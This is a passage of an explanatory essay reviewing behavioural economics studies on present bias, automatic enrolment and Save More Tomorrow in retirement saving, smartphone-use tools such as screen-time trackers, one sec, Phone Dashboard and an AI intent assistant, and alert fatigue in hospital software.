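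It is less certain that the effect came from better foresight. The informed group did see a higher return to working longer, as the theory requires. But Liebman and Luttmer's earlier survey had found that people generally already thought an extra year of work would raise their benefits, and by somewhat more than the economists' rough estimate. So the materials may have strengthened a belief that was already a little too optimistic. The materials also explained the advantages of waiting to claim benefits, but had no statistically significant effect on whether people had started claiming. A year later, only a third of the informed group remembered the brochure. Liebman and Luttmer say they can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the general message that working longer is good, which Leon's story conveyed without any facts about benefit rules.

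They also cite Mastrobuoni's study of the statements that the Social Security Administration mailed to workers. The statements improved workers' knowledge of their benefits. The estimated effect on retirement was small, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

### Impatience with nothing to wait for

In a standard experiment on patience, participants might say how much money today would be as good to them as $50 in twelve months. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) paired such questions with "atemporal mirrors", which involved no delay. Participants valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", with each shrinking leaving 96% of the previous amount, and received any winnings immediately. This question had a correct answer, $30.64. After 84 shrinkings, the counterpart of a seven-year delay, the $50 is worth $1.62.

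In the mirrors, which involved no delays, participants made the same pattern of choices as they did with real delays. They undervalued money that had shrunk a few times and overvalued money that had shrunk many times. In a study of time, this would look like severe short-run impatience that fades as the delay gets longer. With real delays, the annual impatience implied by people's choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve shrinkings, or 86% as much. People's answers in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34, similar to what other researchers found when the same people answered identical questions about delays several months apart.

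Enke and colleagues got a similar figure from a different experiment. They asked participants how certain they were of each choice and repeated some of the questions. When people were fully certain and gave the same answer twice, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as strong as in the other choices. By this measure, mistakes explain at least 90% of the decline. In another experiment they made the questions harder, for example by writing $40 as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" and allowing 25 seconds. People became less certain, and the hyperbolic pattern grew stronger.

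These percentages describe how impatience changes with the length of the delay. They don't mean that 86% or 90% of all impatience is a mistake. The researchers chose the 4% shrinking rate, so the mirrors can't measure how much people care about the future.

The difficulty also differs somewhat from the one Gabaix and Laibson describe. People in the mirror task didn't have to imagine a future feeling; they knew all the numbers but had trouble combining them. Enke and colleagues note that theories based on misjudging the future can't explain this without some reinterpretation. A calculator would have helped more than a vivid description, but it wouldn't always have made people more patient, because those who undervalue money after a short delay tend to overvalue it after a long one. And if extra arithmetic under time pressure makes people more impatient in the short run, an assistant that sends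 a tired user more statistics at eleven could conceivably make that user's impatience worse.

### Disputes over the method

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, question this way of identifying mistakes. In experiments on risky choices, they compared three methods, including asking people how confident they are and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly an error. The methods gave different results about which decisions people could improve.

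In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, Enke and Graeber (2026) reply that they never meant confidence to identify mistakes by itself, but concede that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. For discounting over money, they rely on the agreement between four kinds of evidence: uncertainty, inconsistent answers, the mirrors, and the effect of harder questions. This defence is reasonable, since the critics studied risk rather than delay. However, if careless participants do badly on all four, the evidence is less independent than it looks.

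Mirror tasks about lotteries have caused a similar argument. Critics think many participants misunderstood what the mirrors would pay, and propose dropping everyone who made any mistake on the comprehension questions, which removes 75% of the sample. Oprea replies that this rule greatly overestimates how confused people still were when the experiment began. If participants misread the shrinking task in the same way, the 86% figure would be too high.

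### How much is left for temptation

Gabaix and Laibson say that their mechanism coexists with present bias, which they left out of the model to isolate the effect of poor forecasting. Enke and colleagues tested for present bias by moving both options into the future, as in the choice between sleep and a video on Thursday. When they delayed both payments by four or six months, implied annual impatience fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points. This happened with both hypothetical money and real vouchers for food deliveries.

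Complexity doesn't seem to be the cause. People who were unsure of their choices didn't show the effect more strongly, and in the mirrors the equivalent change had the opposite effect, so mistakes may even hide some present bias. The remaining present bias is still much smaller than the usual estimates suggest. Those estimates often come from fitting the β model to the whole pattern of choices. Fitting it to the mirrors in the same way gives a β of 0.85, although no time passes and the correct value is 1.

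So for money, difficulty with the calculation explains most of the decline in impatience over longer delays, and a modest preference for the present remains. Nobody can apply that split directly to the videos, because someone who receives $40 today doesn't have to spend it today, so it probably tempts them less than an episode that is about to start. Enke and colleagues think their findings might extend to choices about consumption, but say that testing this will take new kinds of experiments.

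The experiment in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* did involve something other than the timing of money, but its results are weak. Its 357 participants could get a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they didn't. When deciding early cost a dollar, 12 of 120 people still paid to lock in their privacy. When waiting for more information cost a dollar, 17 of 118 still waited. The paper emphasizes a larger shift: 61% of people postponed the decision when deciding early cost a dollar, up from 22% when both options were free. But people who didn't care when they decided would also have waited for the extra dollar.

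Knowing how confident a user is in their choice may be more useful to an assistant than knowing how much each of the two causes contributes on average. *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber) found that people who worried about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. An assistant could therefore ask users how sure they are before it explains anything. A user who says "I know, I'll be wrecked tomorrow" has little doubt.

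## Retirement saving: telling people what they lose, and changing the default

Liebman and Luttmer's brochure explained rules that most people know little about and a stage of life they haven't reached. Some American employees lose retirement money in a much simpler way, which should be easy to explain. Their employer offers to add to their savings, and they don't take the offer.

### An unclaimed match

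A 401(k) is a workplace retirement account that employees pay into from their salary, and many employers add a matching contribution. In the late 1990s the most common match was 50 cents for each dollar the employee put in, up to 6% of pay. On those terms, someone who earns $40,000 and contributes $2,400 a year gets another $1,200.

Employees can have good reasons to turn down the match. Taking money out before the age of 59½ usually costs a 10% tax penalty, and employees who leave the firm early may forfeit the match because it hasn't yet "vested", or become theirs. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, studied employees to whom neither reason applied, because they were over 59½, their match had vested, and they could withdraw money for any purpose without a penalty. With a 50% match, they could put in $100, receive $50 and take out $150, less income tax, after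 some paperwork and a short wait. Yet at the average firm, 36% of them contributed too little to get the whole match, and they gave up an average of 1.6% of their annual pay, or $507.

The researchers then used a survey to explain to employees what they were giving up. Those who completed it raised their contributions by an estimated 0.67% of income, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. The survey may well have had a small effect, but even the estimated rise would recover only about a fifth of the lost match. The match was worth 1.6% of pay, and at 50 cents on the dollar, employees would have to contribute an extra 3.2% of pay to recover all of it.

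Present bias could explain why someone who understands the loss still does nothing. Suppose the paperwork is as unpleasant as losing $50, and β is 0.7. Doing it today feels like losing $50, while doing it tomorrow feels like losing only $35, and a day's delay loses about $1.40 of match. An employee who expects to do it tomorrow therefore waits, and tomorrow the comparison is the same. After a year they have lost $507, even if they knew that figure all along. If β were 1, the paperwork would seem just as unpleasant tomorrow, so they would fill in the form today. The survey result doesn't prove that present bias was the cause, since employees who distrusted the plan would also have ignored the explanation.

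### What people planned to do

In 2000 a large company offered its employees one-hour seminars on saving goals, investing and debt. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea matched attendance to the company's 401(k) records, and *Saving For Retirement on the Path of Least Resistance* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) reports the results. On a form at the end of the seminar, 12% of respondents said they would start contributing to the plan. Since 88% of attendees already belonged to it, practically every non-member who attended was planning to join. By the end of June only 14% of them had, compared with 7% of non-members who hadn't attended.

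Attending a seminar may therefore have doubled enrolment, but people who choose to spend an hour on retirement saving are probably keener to save already. The estimate could also be too low, because some attendees had only a few weeks to act before the researchers counted. In either case, the forms were far more optimistic than the records, and many earlier evaluations of financial education had relied on what attendees said they would do.

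A survey at another company found an even wider gap. Out of every 100 employees who answered, 68 said they saved too little, and 24 of those planned to raise their contributions in the next few months. Four months later, 3 of the 24 had done so. Those who said they saved too little did save less, contributing 5.8% of pay on average, compared with 9.0% among those who thought their rate was about right. Choi and colleagues caution that it isn't clear what people mean when they say they save too little. But ignorance of their own saving is unlikely to explain why the other 21 didn't carry out their plans.

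### Changing what happens to people who do nothing

Under automatic enrolment, a company signs new employees up for the 401(k) at a preset contribution rate and in a preset fund unless they opt out. Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) is the classic study. Choi and colleagues studied four companies that switched to automatic enrolment. Six months after joining, between 25% and 43% of employees hired before the change were in the plan, compared with between 86% and 96% of those hired after it.

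Few of the new members left. In a typical year, about 2% of people who had joined on their own dropped out, and the rate was only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points higher among people subject to automatic enrolment. If the companies had enrolled many employees who didn't want to save, many more should have left. Choi and colleagues conclude that most employees don't object to saving and had just put it off.

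The same passivity kept many people at a low contribution rate. Before automatic enrolment, the most common contribution at all four companies was 6% of pay, the most that the employer would match. Where the default was 2% or 3%, the most common contribution fell to the default. After three years, between 29% and 48% of participants still had both the default rate and the default fund. Some of them would have saved more if the company had left them to sign up themselves. Madrian and Shea, quoted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), mention simulations in which automatic enrolment lowered total 401(k) savings after only a few years.

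### Save More Tomorrow

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan called Save More Tomorrow to raise these low rates. Employees agree in advance to increase their contributions with each pay rise until they reach a limit or opt out.

In the first trial, which Choi and colleagues describe, a manufacturing company hired a consultant to advise its employees on saving. Seventy-nine employees seemed willing to save more, and the consultant advised them to do so immediately. Another 207 seemed reluctant, and the consultant offered them a plan that would raise their contributions by three percentage points of pay at each annual pay rise. Of these, 162 joined, and 129 stayed in through three pay rises. The average contribution of those who joined, including those who later dropped out, rose from 3.5% of pay to 11.6%. The willing group's average rose from 4.4% to 8.7%.

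The plan combines three features, each aimed at a different obstacle:

- **The delay** acts on present bias, because employees discount a spending cut that starts next year just as they discount the retirement benefit.
- **The link to pay rises** acts on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone on $40,000 who gets a 3.5% rise and goes from contributing 3.5% to 6.5% still takes home about $109 more before tax. After inflation they may well have less, so this works only if people judge their pay in plain dollars.
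- **The automatic continuation** makes use of inertia. Someone who forgets about the plan, or keeps meaning to cancel it, goes on saving more.

Everyone who joined got all three features, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The consultant also didn't assign people at random. Still, many employees who were reluctant to start saving more right away agreed to do so later, as present bias predicts.

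### What remains after people change jobs

Most of the early studies followed employees only while they stayed at the firm. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when people leave. At nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual contribution increases or both, they compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

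For each employee, the researchers calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same savings as the employee had after leaving the job and making any withdrawals. For example, someone who contributes 3% of pay, leaves before the match vests and cashes out 42% of the account has in effect saved 1.7% of pay. The table compares the results with a simple projection from the first year, which assumes that nobody withdraws anything, everyone keeps the match and 85% of employees accept the automatic increases.

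| Change at the firm | Firms | Projected gain, % of income | Gain after job changes and withdrawals, % of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment | 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Automatic increases, added to existing enrolment | 2 | about 2 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

Across all nine firms, the average gain falls from 2.6% of income to 0.6%. One reason is that many employees hired under the old rules catch up by joining later or raising their rates. Another is that between 43% and 90% of employees, depending on the firm, left within five years, and many of them forfeited part of the match.

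Employees also refused the automatic increases much more often than researchers had expected. The 85% figure came from an earlier study that mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could see what employees did when each increase came due, 43% accepted the first, 36% the second and 29% the third. In a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60% accepted the increase. These employees resemble the bedtime user, who agrees at noon to an early night and changes their mind at eleven. But most of them had never planned to save more and just hadn't objected to the company's plan, and some may have found that they couldn't afford it.

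Employees who left a firm cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. During the study period, an employer could close any account under $1,000 and send the former employee a cheque. Almost all of that money left the retirement system, so people who had saved without doing anything could lose their savings the same way. But people also cashed out about 35% of the money in accounts of $10,000 to $20,000, which employers couldn't pay out without being asked. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias explains both why automatic saving works at first and why people spend the money as soon as they can reach it. However, some of these people had presumably just lost their jobs and may have needed the money for rent.

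The blog post *The Edlin factor strikes again (2025)* treats the new estimate as another case of a published effect that shrinks when re-examined. The Edlin factor is the number by which a sceptical reader should multiply a published estimate to get a realistic one. The criticism is fair for the 85% figure, but the finding that defaults have a large effect on who joins a plan still holds. Most of the shrinkage comes from measuring how much people end up with instead of who joins.

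The long-run gain from automatic enrolment, 0.6% of income, is also close to the 0.67% from the survey about the unclaimed match. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the survey estimate is imprecise, covers only people who completed the survey and doesn't subtract later withdrawals. Still, the evidence that defaults work better than explanation is much stronger for joining a plan than for building up wealth.

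### Inertia without temptation

The power of defaults does not prove a motivational bias, even though the company changed neither the payoffs nor what employees knew about them. An employee who never thinks about their pension will also stay wherever the company puts them. Rational inattention predicts this, and it also fits the fact that highly paid employees, who have more money at stake, move away from the default faster. Employees may also take the default as the company's advice, in which case they learn something from it.

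The economist Taha Choukhmane has another explanation, which Choi and colleagues summarise. He assumes that changing one's contribution takes time and trouble equivalent to about $250, that the match vests slowly and that people change jobs often. A new employee who may leave before the match vests then has little reason to join immediately, and one the company has already enrolled has little reason to go to the trouble of opting out. Those outside the plan join later, as their match vests. This explanation doesn't involve temptation, but it doesn't account for the employees over 59½. Their match had already vested, and at $507 a year they would have made up for the $250 of trouble in six months.

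Reminders test attention more directly. *Getting to the Top of Mind* (Karlan, McConnell and colleagues, 2010) starts from a model in which people keep track of everyday spending but overlook some larger upcoming bills, such as school fees or car registration. For example, someone who earns $2,000 a month and will have one $300 bill every month for a year would spend $1,700 a month on everything else if they foresaw all the bills. If they foresee only the first bill and half of the other 11, they expect 6.5 bills instead of 12, so they set aside $162.50 a month and spend $1,837.50. After paying the first bill, they are $137.50 short and have to borrow. They look like someone who can't resist spending, even though they value the future as much as the present.

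A reminder should help this person, especially one that mentions a specific bill. Karlan and colleagues tested this with banks in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines. Customers had just opened accounts to save for a goal, and the researchers randomly chose some to get a monthly reminder by text message or letter. Reminders increased the amount saved at the bank by 6%, and those that mentioned the customer's goal were twice as effective as those that didn't. The overall effect was about as large as that of a commitment account in an earlier Philippine study. So attention matters, at least for people who have already decided to save and opened an account for it.

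The published version of the study, *Getting to the Top of the Mind* by Karlan, McConnell and colleagues, is more cautious about the theory and reports that the results don't fit neatly into existing models. Messages worked particularly well when they mentioned both the goal and the financial reward for reaching it, which could make saving more appealing as well as easier to remember. The researchers found no evidence that additional late reminders increased the effect, whereas the bedtime assistant's approach relies on the assumption that every extra reminder will prevent a few more lapses.

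Reminders can also do harm that the sender doesn't see. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Medina in which reminders to pay a credit card bill led to more overdraft fees on people's current accounts. Karlan and colleagues measured savings only at the bank that sent the reminders, so they can't say how much customers' total savings rose.

### The employee who read the letter

Suppose an employee tells an information-flooding assistant that they want the full employer match. The assistant sends a clear letter explaining that they are losing $507 a year. The employee replies, "You're right, I should sort that out," and does nothing. As with the bedtime user, the assistant writes a better letter and eventually concludes that the employee doesn't care enough about $507 a year to fill out a form.

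If the same employee had joined a firm with automatic enrolment, they would probably have stayed in the plan, and the assistant would have concluded that they value saving. The employee did nothing in both cases, so their inaction is better evidence of how the company set up the plan than of what they want.

The assistant could learn more by offering to fill in the form and asking whether the higher contribution should start now or in January, a choice of dates like the one for Thursday's video. Someone who agrees only to January probably cares about the match, while someone who refuses both may have a good reason that the letter missed. People who agree to January may not go through with it, but 80% of those who signed up for Save More Tomorrow stayed in through three pay rises. In the 21 plans, fewer than half of the employees accepted even the first increase that their company had scheduled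 for them. The comparison is rough because the firms and terms differed, but it suggests that people are more likely to stick to an increase they chose themselves.

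## Phone use: tracking, messages, delays and limits

Someone who wants to spend less time on their phone has to act on that wish every time they pick it up, while someone who wants to save more for retirement may only have to act once. Phones also record what people do, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they will do. Software makers have responded to complaints about overuse in four main ways. They show people how long they spend on their phones, ask them to think first, make them wait, or let them set limits in advance.

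### Knowing the number

Apple and Google launched screen-time trackers in 2018. If people overuse their phones because they don't know how much they use them, a tracker that shows the exact figure should help a lot. Zimmermann (2021) tested this in *Your Screen-Time App Is Keeping Track*, a field study of 242 people. Tracking made them more aware of their phone use but was less likely to reduce it.

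Zimmermann's *Why We Prefer Awareness Over Action in the Attention Economy* describes university students who turned on tracking and submitted screenshots of their usage. They became better at estimating their screen time, and many enjoyed the experience, but their recorded use didn't fall. Nearly half (48%) said that tracking hadn't changed their behaviour. They probably wanted to cut down, because about 90% of students in a survey at the same university wanted to use their phones less and had already tried.

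Accurate information doesn't always give people a reason to cut down on phone use. For *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram*, Saha (2025) asked 25 people to estimate their phone use every day for two weeks. They often underestimated their time on social media but overestimated their time on entertainment apps. Someone who learns that they spend less time on entertainment apps than they feared may reasonably worry less about it.

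In an online study, Zimmermann asked 139 people about tracking and more restrictive tools, such as blocking. People preferred tracking even though they rated it as less effective for reducing screen time, and this pattern was strongest among the most phone-dependent people. This complicates the case for limits, because the people with the most to gain from them may be the least willing to use them. Zimmermann suggests that measuring a habit can feel like progress towards changing it. Present bias could also explain the preference, since blocking takes away pleasure immediately. Some people may only want to know how much they use their phones. An assistant that gave everyone the tool they liked best would often recommend tracking and get good reviews, even though people expect tracking to help less.

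In other experiments that Zimmermann describes, turning the screen black and white reduced screen time by about 18%, more than either tracking or goals with time limits. A grey screen makes the phone duller without giving people information or forbidding anything. In the bedtime example, lowering the value of the videos from 6 to 5 would reduce the user's lapses from 73% of nights to 50%. But the user can turn the colours back on at any time.

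### Interrupting people

The app one sec interrupts people when they try to open an app they have chosen to use less. It shows a message and an animation, which lasts six seconds by default, and then lets them continue or go back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, people went back in 36% of cases. They also made 37% fewer attempts to open the apps in the sixth week than in the first. Together, these changes reduced openings by 57%. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, because people may install such an app when their use is unusually high. Time spent in the apps may also have fallen by less than 57%, since each visit could last longer.

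In a second experiment, Grüning and colleagues separated the three parts of the interruption. They offered real viral clips from social media to 500 people online and varied what happened before the clip played. The option to back out reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message asking people to think had no effect.

People could always close the app, but the button to go back makes leaving as easy as continuing, at a moment when they would otherwise act out of habit. In the bedtime assistant's own formula, an interruption that made the habit weights equal, instead of strongly favouring watching, would lower the predicted lapse rate from 73% to 40% with no change in the information cost. The assistant never tries this because it treats the weights as fixed. However, the experiment tested only one kind of message, and a message with facts that people didn't know might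 have done better.

Over longer periods the results are harder to interpret. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning et al., 2024) analysed data from 1,039 people who had used one sec for 13.4 weeks on average. They tried to open their chosen apps less and less often, but became more likely to continue when they did try. The researchers think people were opening the apps more intentionally, but users may also have learned to tap through the interruption. Phone use seemed to rise when people took breaks from one sec and fall again soon after they came back, so they apparently still needed the interruption. The study recruited people through a banner inside the app, so anyone who had already deleted it couldn't take part.

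Some pop-ups do work, however. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) monitored 104 people for a week as they scrolled through short videos. After 15 minutes, the phone either showed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually made the video harder to see, or vibrated more and more strongly. People stopped soonest after the pop-up. Impulsive people also rated it the most effective of the three, while the others rated all three about the same. But people who didn't stop right away soon came to rate the pop-up much lower, while their ratings of the fading video held steady. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that simple reminders mainly help people who are already motivated to stop.

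A pop-up also interrupts the video, so its effect may have little to do with its wording. The same is true of Wellspent, an iPhone app that covers the screen with a reminder when a session exceeds the user's own limit. Users choose the reminder's tone and an alternative activity, such as reading, and can dismiss the reminder to keep using the app. In a three-week randomised trial with 70 people, Wellspent reduced time on each person's most problematic app by an estimated 29 minutes a day (Keller, 2026, *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*).

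This estimate is probably too high. Only 45 people provided complete enough data on minutes, and the Wellspent group started higher. It went from 77 minutes a day to 46, while the control group went from 59 to 63, so the final difference was only 17 minutes. A group that starts unusually high will often fall somewhat without help. The trial's main outcome, a scale of problematic social media use, showed no statistically significant improvement. One of the paper's authors also co-founded the company that makes the app.

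In the trial's first week of reminders, Wellspent recorded 19,522 of them, or about 80 per person per day, although a bug that repeated dismissed reminders may have inflated the count. People left the app they were using within a minute of only 33% of the reminders. The following week, when using Wellspent was voluntary, the figure was 34%, so people don't seem to have become numb to the reminders over the two weeks.

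### Limits that people set themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. Everyone installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these. The researchers then let a randomly chosen group set a daily limit for each app. When someone reached a limit, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Most people could "snooze" the limit to get more time, usually after a delay, but one group couldn't.

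Setting limits was optional and brought no reward, but 89% of the group set at least one strict enough to affect their usual use. In the final three weeks, 78% still had such limits. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a 16% reduction. The control group could also see their screen time in Phone Dashboard, so the reduction is the effect of adding limits to tracking.

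Any change to a limit took effect the next day, so people were always deciding about tomorrow's videos rather than the one in front of them, just as the bedtime user decides at noon. This may help explain why so many people accepted limits here, when people in Zimmermann's study preferred to track.

To measure how much people valued the limits, Allcott and colleagues asked them to choose repeatedly between keeping the feature for three weeks and receiving various amounts of money instead. A small number of people received one of their choices, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, so people were giving up money to spend about seven and a half hours less over the three weeks on apps they could otherwise use for free.

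Like wanting the bedtime lock, paying for limits suggests temptation. However, Phone Dashboard also warned people five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit, and an inattentive person might pay for the warnings. About 42% of people wouldn't pay anything for the limits. Studies of exercise contracts have found that people sometimes accept commitments by mistake or to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues consider this less likely here, because people kept their limits for weeks and those who valued them more tended to report more trouble controlling their phone use.

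The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day. They would have cut it by 53 if everyone had kept to the limits they had set, and the difference came mainly from snoozing. People spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, for which they were less likely to have set limits, so their total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes.

Another part of the experiment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, with no detectable shift to other apps. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the six apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that using social media is partly a habit, which weakens when people use it less.

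The surveys tested the effect of information more directly. Allcott and colleagues told people how much they had used the apps in the past three weeks, then asked them to predict their use over the next three and offered a reward for accuracy. People in the control group still repeatedly guessed too low, by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. The error is small, so most people had a fairly good idea of how much they would use their phones, and a tracker would have little to correct.

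### How 22 minutes becomes 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of people's use of the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. This figure comes from a model that combines temptation with habit.

Suppose that x is the time someone spends on the apps and u(x) is what that time is worth to them when they plan ahead. When the moment comes, they choose as if it were worth

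u(x) + γx

where γ is the strength of the temptation. If γ is zero, they do what they planned. If it is positive, every minute seems better than it did in advance, so they use the apps for longer. This has much the same effect as a β below 1. Someone who expects their future temptation to be weaker than γ will predict too little use, as the control group did.

Past use also builds up a stock of habit, s, which makes the apps more appealing:

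s(tomorrow) = ρ × (s(today) + x(today))

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the habit fades. If someone uses the apps less today, they will want them a little less tomorrow, so they will use them less then too, and the habit will weaken again. Allcott and colleagues estimated the strength of habit mainly from how long people kept their use down after the payments ended. With these estimates, the 22 minutes saved by limits grow to 48 in the long run.

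The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation. People's frequent snoozing suggests they didn't, in which case temptation accounts for more than 31%. But the 31% also depends on assumptions about how habits fade, which a 12-week experiment can't fully test. It is also an average, and participants varied widely. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A feed that ranks posts by engagement would count all of those minutes as signs of what people want.

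*Digital addiction*, a policy brief published by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in June 2026, discusses how far the results apply today. The experiment took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people spent more time on screens, and before short videos became so common. Participants were recruited through online advertisements and weren't representative of American adults, although adjusting for the demographic differences raises the estimate. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal amount of use, and they expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. Most phones already have such a feature, often deep in a settings menu, and few people use it.

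The improvement in overall well-being from the limits was small and not statistically significant, though people reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phone. Allcott and colleagues point out that people can use social media more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it.

### Strict limits and abandoned ones

People soon ignore a limit that is easy to override, but they may get annoyed and delete the app if they can't override it at all. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the two extremes with Apple's Screen Time, which has a button for ignoring the limit, and Freedom, which can block websites with no way to override the block. Earlier research generally found that stricter tools reduce screen time more, but only while people keep using them.

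The Phone Dashboard figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose a lock without a snooze button achieved the full 53-minute reduction, and anyone who abandoned it went back to their old habits. The actual limits saved about 22 minutes, so the lock would save more only if at least 42% of people kept it. People might also set looser limits if they knew they couldn't snooze them. Only about 4% of the people with access to limits permanently opted out during the experiment, but most of them had a snooze button.

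People may also overestimate their willingness to return to a strict tool. Haliburton and colleagues describe a study of more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a program for reducing time online. Users were optimistic that they would go back to a stricter setting after giving it up, but the study cast doubt on whether people ever do.

A delay before the snooze takes effect could make a limit flexible but still useful. If the delay were long enough for the videos to feel like a future pleasure, the user at bedtime would decide as they do at noon. They would ask for more time on only 12% of nights, and could still watch when they had a good reason. The delay needed depends on how quickly temptation fades. Phone Dashboard randomly assigned people to delays of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or to no snooze, which could help show how long the delay should be. In June 2026, Allcott and colleagues described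 the results as forthcoming.

SwitchTube, an Android app for watching YouTube, has a Focus mode that opens with a search bar and hides recommendations, and an Explore mode that is full of them. Lukoff and colleagues asked 46 people to use each mode for a week and then a version that let them switch between the two. Participants rated the switchable version highest for how well it supported their goals, with a median of 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for Focus and 4.3 for Explore. The difference between the switchable version and Focus could be due to chance. Participants also always used the switchable version last, after two weeks of getting used to the app.

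Users can switch freely, so SwitchTube is hardly a commitment device. But it lets people look for a video about fixing a flat tyre without first seeing a page of entertainment. They often turned on recommendations once they had watched what they came for.

Focus mode didn't reduce viewing time. People spent a median of 145 minutes a week in it, compared with 117 in Explore, yet they were more satisfied with Focus. The researchers had also surveyed 606 YouTube users about what they wanted to change. Only 37% of the goals were about spending less time, while 51% were about watching more of some kinds of video or less of others. An assistant that counted every extra minute as a lapse would often be wrong about what the user wanted.

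### Assistants that watch the screen

Simple website blocking is frustrating because the same site can be work at one time and a distraction at another. One person interviewed for *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had to turn off a blocker to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted even more time. The researchers built Intent Assistant, an AI system for computers, to tell work from distraction.

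The user types what they intend to do, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make this more specific. Every two seconds, the model compares a screenshot with the stated intention and scores the user's distraction from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or above for four seconds, the assistant sends a polite message asking whether the user would like to return to their task. It repeats the message every 30 seconds until they do, then praises them. The assistant works the same way when the user says they want to relax with YouTube, and may then treat work email as a distraction.

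Twenty-two people used Intent Assistant for a week. They spent another week with a program that only recorded their activity, and another with a plain reminder that displayed their intention and repeated it every 25 minutes. They were off task 10.4% of the time with Intent Assistant, compared with 16.6% with the plain reminder. The language model that sent the messages also classified activity as on or off task, so people may partly have learned to avoid whatever it flagged. But they also rated their activity as closer to their intentions, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 4.23. One participant, who often stayed up late at the computer, felt able to go to bed earlier.

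Of the tools described here, Intent Assistant is one of the closest to an information-flooding assistant, because it responds to a continuing lapse by repeating the same message. Unlike such an assistant, it never treats the user as having stopped caring about the goal. It also asks users to decide what they want before the temptation appears, which seems to help by itself. People reported better concentration with the plain reminder than with the program that only recorded their activity, and 77% of them said in interviews that typing an intention had helped.

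The experiment tested the assistant as a whole, so it can't show whether the repeated messages added anything to the first one. People did rate Intent Assistant as more disruptive than either of the other programs, and 41% complained in interviews that it interrupted their work or added to it. Some of its messages were mistaken, and a better model than the one it used, Gemini 2.0 Flash, should make fewer such errors. But even correct messages interrupt people, and they repeat after 30 seconds.

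## Repeated warnings: hospital alerts and chatbot reminders

Hospital software has been showing correct warnings to busy doctors for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or takes something else that reacts badly with it. The doctor can follow the warning or override it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings when they get too many.

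The information-flooding assistant assumes that people make mistakes because they lack information. That assumption fits a doctor who misses a dangerous drug interaction better than it fits someone who stays up late watching videos. The doctor isn't tempted to write a harmful prescription, so they probably didn't know about the interaction or didn't notice it. Extra warnings should therefore have their best chance of working here.

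### Alerts that doctors had already dismissed

Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

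Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they saw per visit. For example, if a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts it 40% of the time, a clinician who gets two would accept each one 28% of the time.

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each one | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
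| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |

From the fourth reminder on, each added reminder lowers the total number that the clinician acts on. If one of five reminders is urgent, the clinician acts on it in 10% of visits, compared with 40% if it were the only reminder. The 40% is invented, but the total would start to fall at the fourth reminder with any other starting figure. The bedtime assistant's formula has no such turning point.

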